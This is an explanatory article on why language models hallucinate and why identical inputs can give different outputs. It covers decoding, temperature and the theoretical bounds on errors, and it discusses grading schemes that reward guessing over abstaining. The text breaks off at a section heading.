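# Why language models keep hallucinating despite consistency controls, and why identical inputs can give different outputs

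## What do hallucination, consistency and nondeterminism mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing fixes statistical patterns in the model's parameters, and the model uses these patterns to answer a question one small piece of text at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with a conversational interface, and search engines, coding tools and customer-service software now use the same kind of model.

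Language models give some answers that read well but are false, which is usually called hallucination. They can also answer the same question differently on a second try, sometimes even after the operator has switched off the random element in the software. Correctness and repeatability are separate properties, so making a model repeat its answers would not necessarily stop it from making things up. It could repeat the same false answer every time, and an answer that changes between tries can still be right.

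### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. The software cuts the user's text into tokens, and the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

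p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature. Lowering it concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest logits, and raising it spreads probability more evenly across the vocabulary.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has only three possible first tokens: "Haruki" with a logit of 2, "Jon" with 1 and "Annie" (for Annie Ernaux, the 2022 winner) with 0. At T = 1 the formula gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. "Haruki" rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and falls to 51% at T = 2. Temperature changes how often the model samples the less likely tokens, but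 it doesn't change the order, so "Haruki" stays more likely than "Jon" at any temperature.

Next, a procedure called the decoder picks one token. If it uses sampling, it draws the token at random according to the probabilities. The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Many systems also trim the list of candidates before drawing. In top-p sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, the decoder keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales them to sum to one, and draws from those. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, it keeps "Haruki" and "Jon", with rescaled probabilities of 73% and 27%, and drops "Annie". It keeps more tokens when the probabilities are spread more evenly. An older method,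 top-k sampling, keeps the same number every time.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, "Haruki" in the example, without a random draw. A temperature of zero is meant to produce this behavior. The temperature formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software treats the setting as a request for greedy decoding. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting at all, so users cannot always make this request.

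However the decoder chooses a token, that token joins the input and the model runs the whole computation again for the next one. Once "Haruki" is in the text, the model uses it in computing the next logits, and "Murakami" is almost certain to follow. In Liu and colleagues' example, the answer goes on to mention novels about alienation and surrealism. That describes Murakami's books fairly well, but he did not win the prize the answer credits him with. Later text can correct an earlier statement, but the loop never goes back to replace a token.

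Because the loop picks one token at a time, greedy decoding can also miss the most probable complete answer. Suppose the most likely first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.5, while another first token has 0.4 and its best continuation has 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first path, which has a total probability of 0.30, and misses the second, which has 0.36. Checking every path is infeasible. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different sequences of twenty tokens. Even the most probable sequence may be false, because the formula includes no measure of truth.

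### What counts as a hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and adds that they are quite unlike human hallucinations, which are perceptual. This description doesn't specify what a statement must contradict to count as false, which is sometimes a text the user supplied, such as an article to summarise, and sometimes the facts about the world.

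The two standards can give different results. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when a supplied document says Google was founded in 2001. The answer is correct but contradicts the document. A summary can also be faithful to an article that is wrong. Liu and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and then to summarisation, where it covered anything the document did not support, true or not. As models began to answer questions without a document, the word spread to false statements in general.

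Liu and colleagues try to combine the older meanings in one definition. An evaluator specifies a reference, such as a document, a database or the official list of Nobel laureates, and a rule for which source takes priority when sources conflict. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference. A claim that can't be checked against the reference counts as unknown and does not automatically make the output a hallucination. The definition doesn't specify which reference is right, but it requires anyone who reports a hallucination rate to name the one they used.

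Researchers use the standard labels for hallucinations inconsistently. An "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source or the user's prompt. "Extrinsic" has at least two meanings. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use it for added material that cannot be confirmed from the source and may well be true. Kalai and colleagues use it for statements that contradict the training data or external reality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a proposal to limit the term "hallucination" itself to mismatches with the evidence a model was supposed to use, and to treat factual accuracy as a separate subject.

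A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or not supported by the material the model was given. This broad definition is the practical one for anyone who has to rely on the output. Residual hallucination is what remains after measures to prevent or detect it.

### What counts as consistency

The simplest way to check consistency is to ask the same question several times with sampling on and compare the meanings of the answers. "Jon Fosse" and "the Norwegian writer Jon Fosse", for example, are the same answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an exact version of this test. It uses the model's greedy answer and fifteen more samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5, and treats two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. A wrong answer is a "self-consistent error" if all sixteen answers are equivalent, and inconsistent if even one sample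 differs in meaning.

Whether an error looks stable in a test of this kind depends partly on the temperature the tester chooses. With the invented Nobel logits, fifteen draws in a row would all begin with "Haruki" about 12% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 76% of the time at 0.25, even though the model and its logits are the same in both cases.

Consistency can also mean that the answer stays the same when the prompt's wording changes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) studies this with multiple-choice questions, varying the prompt by, for example, shuffling the options. It measures the probability that two versions of the prompt, picked independently at random, lead to the same choice, and counts a question as stable if that probability is at least 0.8. If eight in ten versions lead to one choice and the rest to another, the probability is 0.8² +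 0.2² = 0.68, so an 80% majority is not enough. With nine in ten, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which passes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "robustness" for handling "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" equally well, and "consistency" for behaving the same way under identical conditions.

The strictest sense applies to runs that use the same input, the same model, and either greedy decoding or sampling from the same seed. Their outputs can be compared token by token, because these settings aren't meant to introduce any variation between runs.

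A consistency control is any measure meant to make answers agree in one of these senses. Examples include setting the temperature to zero, fixing the seed, voting among several samples, flagging questions when the samples conflict, and using server software built to give the same result every time.

### Right or wrong, repeated or varying

Rabanser and colleagues score how consistently an AI agent succeeds or fails at a task with the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs scores 0. One that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the formula measures only how much the runs agree.

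The Nobel question shows the same thing for factual answers. Suppose a user asks it once and then four more times. The answers in the table are invented.

| | The repeats agree with the first answer | The repeats vary |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | Fosse; then Fosse, Fosse, Fosse, Fosse | Fosse; then Murakami, Fosse, Ernaux, Fosse |
| **First answer wrong** | Murakami; then Murakami, Murakami, Murakami, Murakami (a persistent error) | Murakami; then Ernaux, Fosse, Murakami, Rushdie (a varying error) |

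A user who asks only once cannot tell whether the model answers consistently (the columns). Asking five times shows this, but it doesn't show whether the answers are correct (the rows), because a model can repeat "Murakami" as consistently as "Fosse". To check correctness, the user needs a source other than the model's answers, in this case the Nobel records.

The errors in the bottom row call for different remedies. Ganesh and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates can expose varying errors, while persistent ones require outside fact-checking or better training data. They think a correct answer that changes with the phrasing (top right cell) deserves the same caution as an unstable wrong one, since the next user may phrase the question differently. Kalai and colleagues open with a real example of a varying error. They asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July,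 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Consistency controls move a model from the right-hand column to the left. Whether it becomes consistently right or consistently wrong depends on which answer was already most probable. With the invented logits, sampling at T = 1 starts the answer with "Jon", which is correct, about one time in four. Greedy decoding starts it with "Haruki" every time, which removes the correct answers along with the variation. If the two logits were swapped, greedy decoding would make the model reliably right.

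Repeating an answer is poor evidence that a model is confident in it. Greedy decoding picks "Haruki" every time even though the token's probability is only 67%, and it would do the same at 34% if every other candidate were less likely. A confident error is a wrong answer to which the model gives high probability. Researchers use different cut-offs for "high", so the cut-off should be stated. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

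The table also leaves out abstention, which is declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues invited abstention in their birthday prompt by asking for a date only if the model knew it. They observe that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. Such a model would also be perfectly consistent, but useless.

### Intended and unintended variation

Nondeterminism means getting different outputs from the same input under the same settings. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) divides it into intentional and unintentional parts. The intentional part is sampling, which developers choose because variety is often welcome. They can in principle reproduce a sampled output. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the output is fixed once the model's parameters, the input, the decoding method, the state of the random number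 generator and the numerical environment are all fixed.

All other variation is unintended. The logits may shift slightly between two runs, before any token is sampled. One reason is that servers process requests in batches, often from different users, and the make-up of a batch can affect how the hardware rounds its arithmetic. A system has batch invariance if a request's result is the same to the last bit whatever other requests are in its batch. Most users cannot see or control what else is in the batch.

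The input may also differ without the user's knowledge. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) examine systems that insert the current date into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's text and that the user usually does not see. The model therefore receives different inputs when a user types the same question on Tuesday and Wednesday. They call this "non-determinism" to match the literature, but note that determinism is achievable when configurations are identical. Much of what people call nondeterminism is a deterministic response to a changed condition that nobody recorded. Fixing the seed does not prevent such changes, because the seed controls only the random draws.

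Not all of this variation matters. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) separates technical nondeterminism from differences in the properties that a business process depends on. Two letters answering the same refund request may be equally acceptable if only their wording differs, but not if one grants the refund and the other refuses it.

### Two things called the long tail

In statistics, a distribution has a long tail when a few items are very common and many are rare. Writers on language models use "long tail" for two unrelated kinds of rarity.

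In the web text used for training, a small number of facts appear constantly and most appear seldom. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) calls these rare facts long-tail knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes little-known people and places, specialist knowledge, languages with little written material online, and history with few digitised records, but acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition.

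The other is rarity in the model's behaviour. Rare failures are errors too infrequent to appear in ordinary tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily, so a behaviour absent from every test may still appear in use. The rarity can lie in the input, when only an unusual request triggers the failure. It can also lie in the output. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, stress that a model may answer the same request acceptably almost every time and badly on very rare occasions.

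Errors about rare facts are not necessarily rare. A model asked when an obscure village was founded may give the wrong year every time, and any test that includes the question will catch the error. A rare error can also involve a well-known fact, as when a model names the capital of France correctly in all but one of a million samples. More training text about the village might well fix the first error, but more text about Paris probably wouldn't fix the second, because the training data already mention Paris often enough.

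## Why do language models learn to state falsehoods?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The result is called a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining produces some false statements even if every training document is true, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Nature published the paper in April 2026, revised from a version released in September 2025.

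### From generating text to classifying it

The proof starts with a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. It splits all plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. A classifier must label each text as valid or erroneous. Half of the test items come from the model's training distribution, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The other half are picked at random from E, with each error equally likely. Random guessing would misclassify 50% of the items.

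Any language model can do this task, because it gives every text a probability. Call that probability q(x) for a text x, and write |E| for the number of errors. The classifier labels x valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and erroneous otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error, and err_iiv is the misclassification rate of the classifier built from that model. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more erroneous texts than valid ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the texts above the threshold. If both corrections are small, the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's misclassification rate.

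The factor of two comes from the test's mix of half valid items and half errors. Some of the classifier's mistakes are errors that it accepts as valid. The model generates each of these with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its probability of 1/(2|E|) in the test.

The classifier can also reject valid texts. Valid texts appear half as often in the test as in the training distribution, so doubling this part of the misclassification rate gives the share of the training distribution that lies at or below the threshold. The total probability the model assigns to texts at or below the threshold is within δ of that share. Valid texts account for little of this probability, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the bounds for the two kinds of misclassification gives the inequality.

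Suppose a source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often and a model has learned 700 of them. For each of the other 300, it gives all 365 dates the same probability. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 false ones, so the classifier's threshold is 1 in 364,000. Each learned birthday has a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is above the threshold, while every date for the other 300 people has a probability of 1 in 365,000, which is below it. The classifier therefore rejects 300 true birthdays, which make up 15% of the test, and makes no other mistakes. δ is zero because the model and the source both give the learned birthdays 70% of their probability. Doubling 15% and subtracting |V|/|E|, about 0.3%, gives a minimum error rate of 29.7%. The model's actual error rate is 29.9%, because one guess in 365 is right.

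A model that stated only the 700 birthdays it had learned would make no errors. It would put 100% of its probability above the threshold, compared with 70% for the source, so δ would be 30% and the bound would be negative. The theorem therefore allows a model to be error-free only if it is badly calibrated.

Pretraining penalises such models. It minimises the average of −log q(x) over the training text, a quantity that becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs, such as one of the other 300 birthdays. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that δ is how steeply this loss changes as one scales the probabilities above the threshold up or down. As long as δ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a well-trained base model should have a small δ.

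None of this depends on the model's architecture, or even on predicting one token at a time. The proof does assume error-free training text and a sharp line between valid texts and errors. Real training text contains falsehoods, which should only make matters worse. A more serious restriction is that the bound tells us nothing about true-or-false questions, where |V|/|E| is 1. For multiple-choice questions with one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound:

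err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt

C is the number of choices, and opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can reach. The paper's example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two words before it. Such a model cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same words beginning with "He", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time.

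Some errors of current models have a similar cause. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

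### Facts that appear only once

Misclassification is hardest to avoid for facts that follow no rule. A model can know that *The Shining* came out in 1977 only if its training text included the date, but it can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the two numbers together (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*).

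Statisticians can estimate, from the training text alone, how often a model will face arbitrary facts that the text left out. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20/100, or 20%. This is because, if we set aside each butterfly in turn and look for its species among the other 99, we fail to find it exactly 20 times.

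Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this estimate to language models in a 2024 paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. As Uzunoglu and colleagues restate the result, a model's hallucination rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus the model's calibration error and two terms that shrink as the numbers of false statements and training documents grow. The proof assumes that each training document states one true fact, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that the training data give no clue about which unseen statements are true. It covers models that produce statements unprompted and does not consider abstention.

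The 2025 argument adds questions and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. Each question has one correct answer, which is random and independent of the answers to other questions, so there is no pattern to learn. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then produces a model for which

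err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ).

So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The guaranteed minimum is closer to 20% when there is more training data. With 364 wrong dates per person and a billion training examples, the corrections other than δ lower it by about one percentage point, to 19%. With a million examples, they lower it by about 12 points, to below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient training method can produce a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible for large training sets.

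The 20% is a share of mentions rather than of people. It estimates how often a question will concern somebody whose birthday the training data never gave. The model may still get the once-mentioned birthdays right, since it may have memorised every one of them. The estimate works only if users ask about the same mix of people as appears in the training data, which Kalai and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They expect higher error rates when the mix differs.

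The bound fits the observation that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since most capitals appear many times in the training data and their singleton rate is near zero. Invented references are harder to explain this way. Authors and publishers mention their papers in many places, so few references should be singletons, yet models have often made them up. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the model itself is the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A lower bound allows for such additional causes, but it can't predict how many errors they add.

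### Tests and extensions of the singleton bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2024 bound on data where they controlled how often each fact appeared. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each word or name by looking only at the one before it. They trained each on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound would require a rise to nearly 100% if the models were perfectly calibrated, but it subtracts calibration error, which also grew. When Miao and Kearns fine-tuned larger language models on short biographies, hallucination again rose with the share of such facts. The slope varied a lot between models and datasets, so the theory predicts the direction of the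 effect better than its size.

Miao and Kearns also made calibration worse on purpose by repeating training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples concentrated the model's probability on well-learned facts and cut hallucination by up to 40%, with no loss of accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tried. Developers commonly remove duplicates from training data, but this result is a reason to keep some.

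Das and Srivastava (2026), however, prove in *Innovation* that, under the main assumptions of the 2024 paper, a model hallucinates with high probability if it gives any probability above zero to statements outside its training data. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and more training data alone cannot remove the problem. The imaginary model that stated only its 700 learned birthdays avoids hallucinating because it never produces a new statement.

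Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but clearly wrong for mathematics and much of science. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that if this assumption held everywhere, a model could almost never state a truth that was missing from its training data. Yet they note that while they were working on their paper, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra.

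They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that are plausible given the training data, but that the data neither confirm nor rule out. Each has a probability of being true between α and β. When a model makes claims from this frontier, the expected ratio of true claims ("discoveries") to falsehoods lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every claim has an even chance of being true, the model produces on average one falsehood for each discovery.

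Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a target that postdated the model's knowledge cutoff. Models trained on a larger share of once-seen facts made more discoveries. Removing such facts to reduce hallucination might therefore also reduce a model's ability to find anything new. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a similar trade-off in a more abstract setting, between a model's error rate and the breadth of what it can generate.

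### From base models to assistants

The Is-It-Valid inequality holds for every language model, but it guarantees errors only when δ is small, and pretraining makes δ small. Post-training optimizes for other goals. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model learns from scores for its answers.

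The 20% figure for birthdays is therefore a prediction about base models. An assistant can do better by abstaining, and the theorem doesn't rule out one that makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial example, which combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else. For this reason, OpenAI rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable in its summary of the work, although other researchers have proved that they are inevitable under different definitions.

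In practice, assistants often don't abstain. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

### Why grading rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a falsehood. A model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses a date, and no chance if it abstains. Under this rule, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average when the search finds nothing useful.

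Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

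A model's readiness to guess can strongly affect its accuracy ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. Much of o4-mini's original lead must have come from its greater readiness to guess.

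Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so grading rules can influence a model that never trains on the benchmark itself. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala adds that post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. The argument about grading is less secure than the mathematics of pretraining. The benchmark rules are easy to check and plainly favour guessing, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules and compare the results, so their work doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current assistants comes from grading.

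### Making wrong answers cost points

The remedy they propose is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. A model with a probability c of being right can expect c − L(1 − c) points from answering. To make this break even at a chosen confidence threshold t, set

L = t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 75%, L is 0.75/0.25, so a wrong answer loses 3 points. On average, a model that answers would lose 0.6 points if it is 60% likely to be right, break even at 75%, and gain 0.6 points at 90%. The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3. Thresholds of 50% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1 and 9, and ordinary grading has a threshold of zero.

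The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main AI benchmarks to do the same and to state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. They doubt that separate hallucination tests will have much influence while the best-known leaderboards still reward guessing.

In February 2026 they tried the idea on SimpleQA with four frontier models. Each model answered the questions first on its own and then with a simple safeguard, which had it produce two answers, judge whether they agreed, and abstain if they did not. The table gives the average scores per question.

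| Model | Ordinary accuracy, alone | Ordinary accuracy, with safeguard | Stated penalty of 1, alone | Stated penalty of 1, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard improved every score. It also improved every score when the graders applied the same penalty without stating it in the question (GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28), so the penalty itself matters more for this reversal than stating it does. Stating the penalty still had some effect, raising GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18.

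The models still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, and each would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer isn't enough if it misjudges its chances of being right. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask ordinary questions, so a model that abstains well under an open rubric may not do so in everyday use.

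### Errors about facts the model knows

The singleton bound concerns facts that a model never had the chance to learn. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in which a model has the relevant facts but doesn't apply them. One example asks whether a description fits Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The description mentions major contributions to modern physics and says that the person did not formulate special relativity. That rules out Einstein, but a model may choose him anyway because his name and special relativity appear together so often.

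Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists and used them to test models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families, each at two levels of reasoning and without web search. For each pair, they also asked two separate questions to check whether the model knew the deciding fact about each scientist. Error rates on the main questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In 36% to 80% of these errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. It had answered both incorrectly in at most 5.5% of the errors. Errors almost disappeared when the prompt included both scientists' profiles.

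Models failed in similar ways on everyday problems. Hu and colleagues report that many models, when told that a car wash is 50 metres away, recommend walking there, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions of this general kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

The researchers think that common associations in the training data can outweigh a less common one that the question calls for. They could not inspect the models' training data, so this remains a hypothesis. Every model made fewer errors when the incorrect scientist was more famous than the correct one, so a simple preference for famous names does not explain the errors.

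These findings are compatible with the singleton bound, which sets only a minimum error rate, but they suggest that filling gaps in the training data would leave many errors in place. Hu and colleagues designed their questions to trap models, so their error rates are a poor guide to how many errors would remain in ordinary use. Penalizing wrong answers wouldn't necessarily help either, since the penalty wouldn't make a model abstain when it gives the wrong scientist a high probability.

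## Can hallucination be eliminated, and how much remains in late 2026?

The singleton bound sets a minimum error rate for well-calibrated base models, but it does not rule out an assistant that makes no errors. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue more broadly that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, whatever its architecture, training data or prompt. Their argument uses computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute.

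### The diagonal argument

The proof concerns a simplified "formal world" and has five premises:

1. A language model is a program that always finishes and returns one output for each input.
2. Every input has exactly one correct output. The function f that gives these correct outputs is the "ground truth".
3. The model learns about f only from training examples, each of which pairs an input with its correct output. It may receive any finite number of them.
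4. A model hallucinates if, however long its training lasts, there is still some input for which its output differs from the correct one.
5. The ground truth can be any function that a program could compute.

Xu and colleagues prove that for any fixed training procedure, there is a possible f for which the resulting model gets at least one input wrong. Their proof uses a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

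The method starts with a list of models and a list of all possible inputs. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model. Suppose the first three models give these invented answers to the first three inputs:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Ground truth | no | no | yes |

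The bottom row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal. Model 1 is therefore wrong about question 1, Model 2 about question 2, and so on, so every model on the list makes at least one error. The questions are still answerable, because a program that isn't on the list can compute the ground truth by running each model on its question and reversing the answer.

The argument works for any list of models that a program could generate. Xu and colleagues point out that such a list can include all current language models, because the models' running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. There is therefore a single ground truth on which all of them hallucinate.

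A single error per model might not matter much, so a second theorem extends the result to infinitely many errors per model. The correct answer to the nth question is chosen to differ from the answers of all the first n models, which is always possible when answers can be any text. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, Model 2 about every question from the second onwards, and so on. A third theorem applies the same argument to the list of training stages of any single program, even one with no limit on its running time. In this case, the ground truth that the program gets wrong depends on the program.

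A model therefore can't remove all of its errors by checking its own work, because the model and its checks together are still one program. The same is true of several models that vote.

The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It constructs a ground truth that contradicts the models' own answers. This shows that no training procedure succeeds for every conceivable ground truth, but not that a particular model must get actual facts wrong, such as those about Nobel laureates or drug doses.

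Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of n letters that uses only A and B. There are 2^n of these, or more than a quadrillion when n is 50, and no current model could write them all. That failure counts as hallucination under the fourth premise, but it has little in common with inventing a birthday. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't explain errors on problems that a model has the computing power to solve, which include most of the errors that users complain about. They also say that it doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the ground truth from elsewhere, such as a search engine.

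### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem and strengthen it by constructing one ground truth that every possible program gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. But they argue that we can learn very little about how often a model will be wrong from the number of inputs it gets wrong.

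Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the others incorrectly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users will see an error only about once in a million questions, because the questions after the twentieth have a total probability of 1/2^20.

Suzuki and colleagues therefore measure the probability that a model's output is unacceptable for an input drawn at random from what users ask. They prove that there is a training method that can push this probability below any level above zero, for any ground truth and any mix of questions. The guarantee holds with a probability as close to 100% as one likes, given enough training examples. These must be drawn from the same mix of questions that users will ask, and each must have an acceptable answer.

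The training method in the proof is rote memorisation. The program stores every training question with its answer, repeats the stored answer when the same question comes up, and otherwise returns an empty string. This works because very long inputs are rare, so almost all inputs fall below some chosen length, and there are only finitely many strings up to that length. With enough examples, the program will have stored answers to nearly everything users are likely to type.

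This takes an impractical amount of data. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 2 × 10^24 possible strings of 17 characters, the length of "What is language?" Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case if it assumes nothing about the ground truth. They don't regard this as an estimate of what real models need, since real language has regularities that a model can learn.

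The result is a good answer to the diagonal argument. That argument alone allows an error rate as close to zero as one likes, so frequent hallucination in practice must come from a model's data or its algorithm. But the proof offers no practical way to reach such a rate. The result is also consistent with the singleton bound, because the memoriser's enormous training set leaves out almost nothing that users will ask about.

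Whether a small probability of hallucination is negligible also depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues compare hallucination to information loss in data compression, where engineers accept the small risk that Claude Shannon's source coding theorem allows. They concede that other fields may be less tolerant.

### A model that declines to answer

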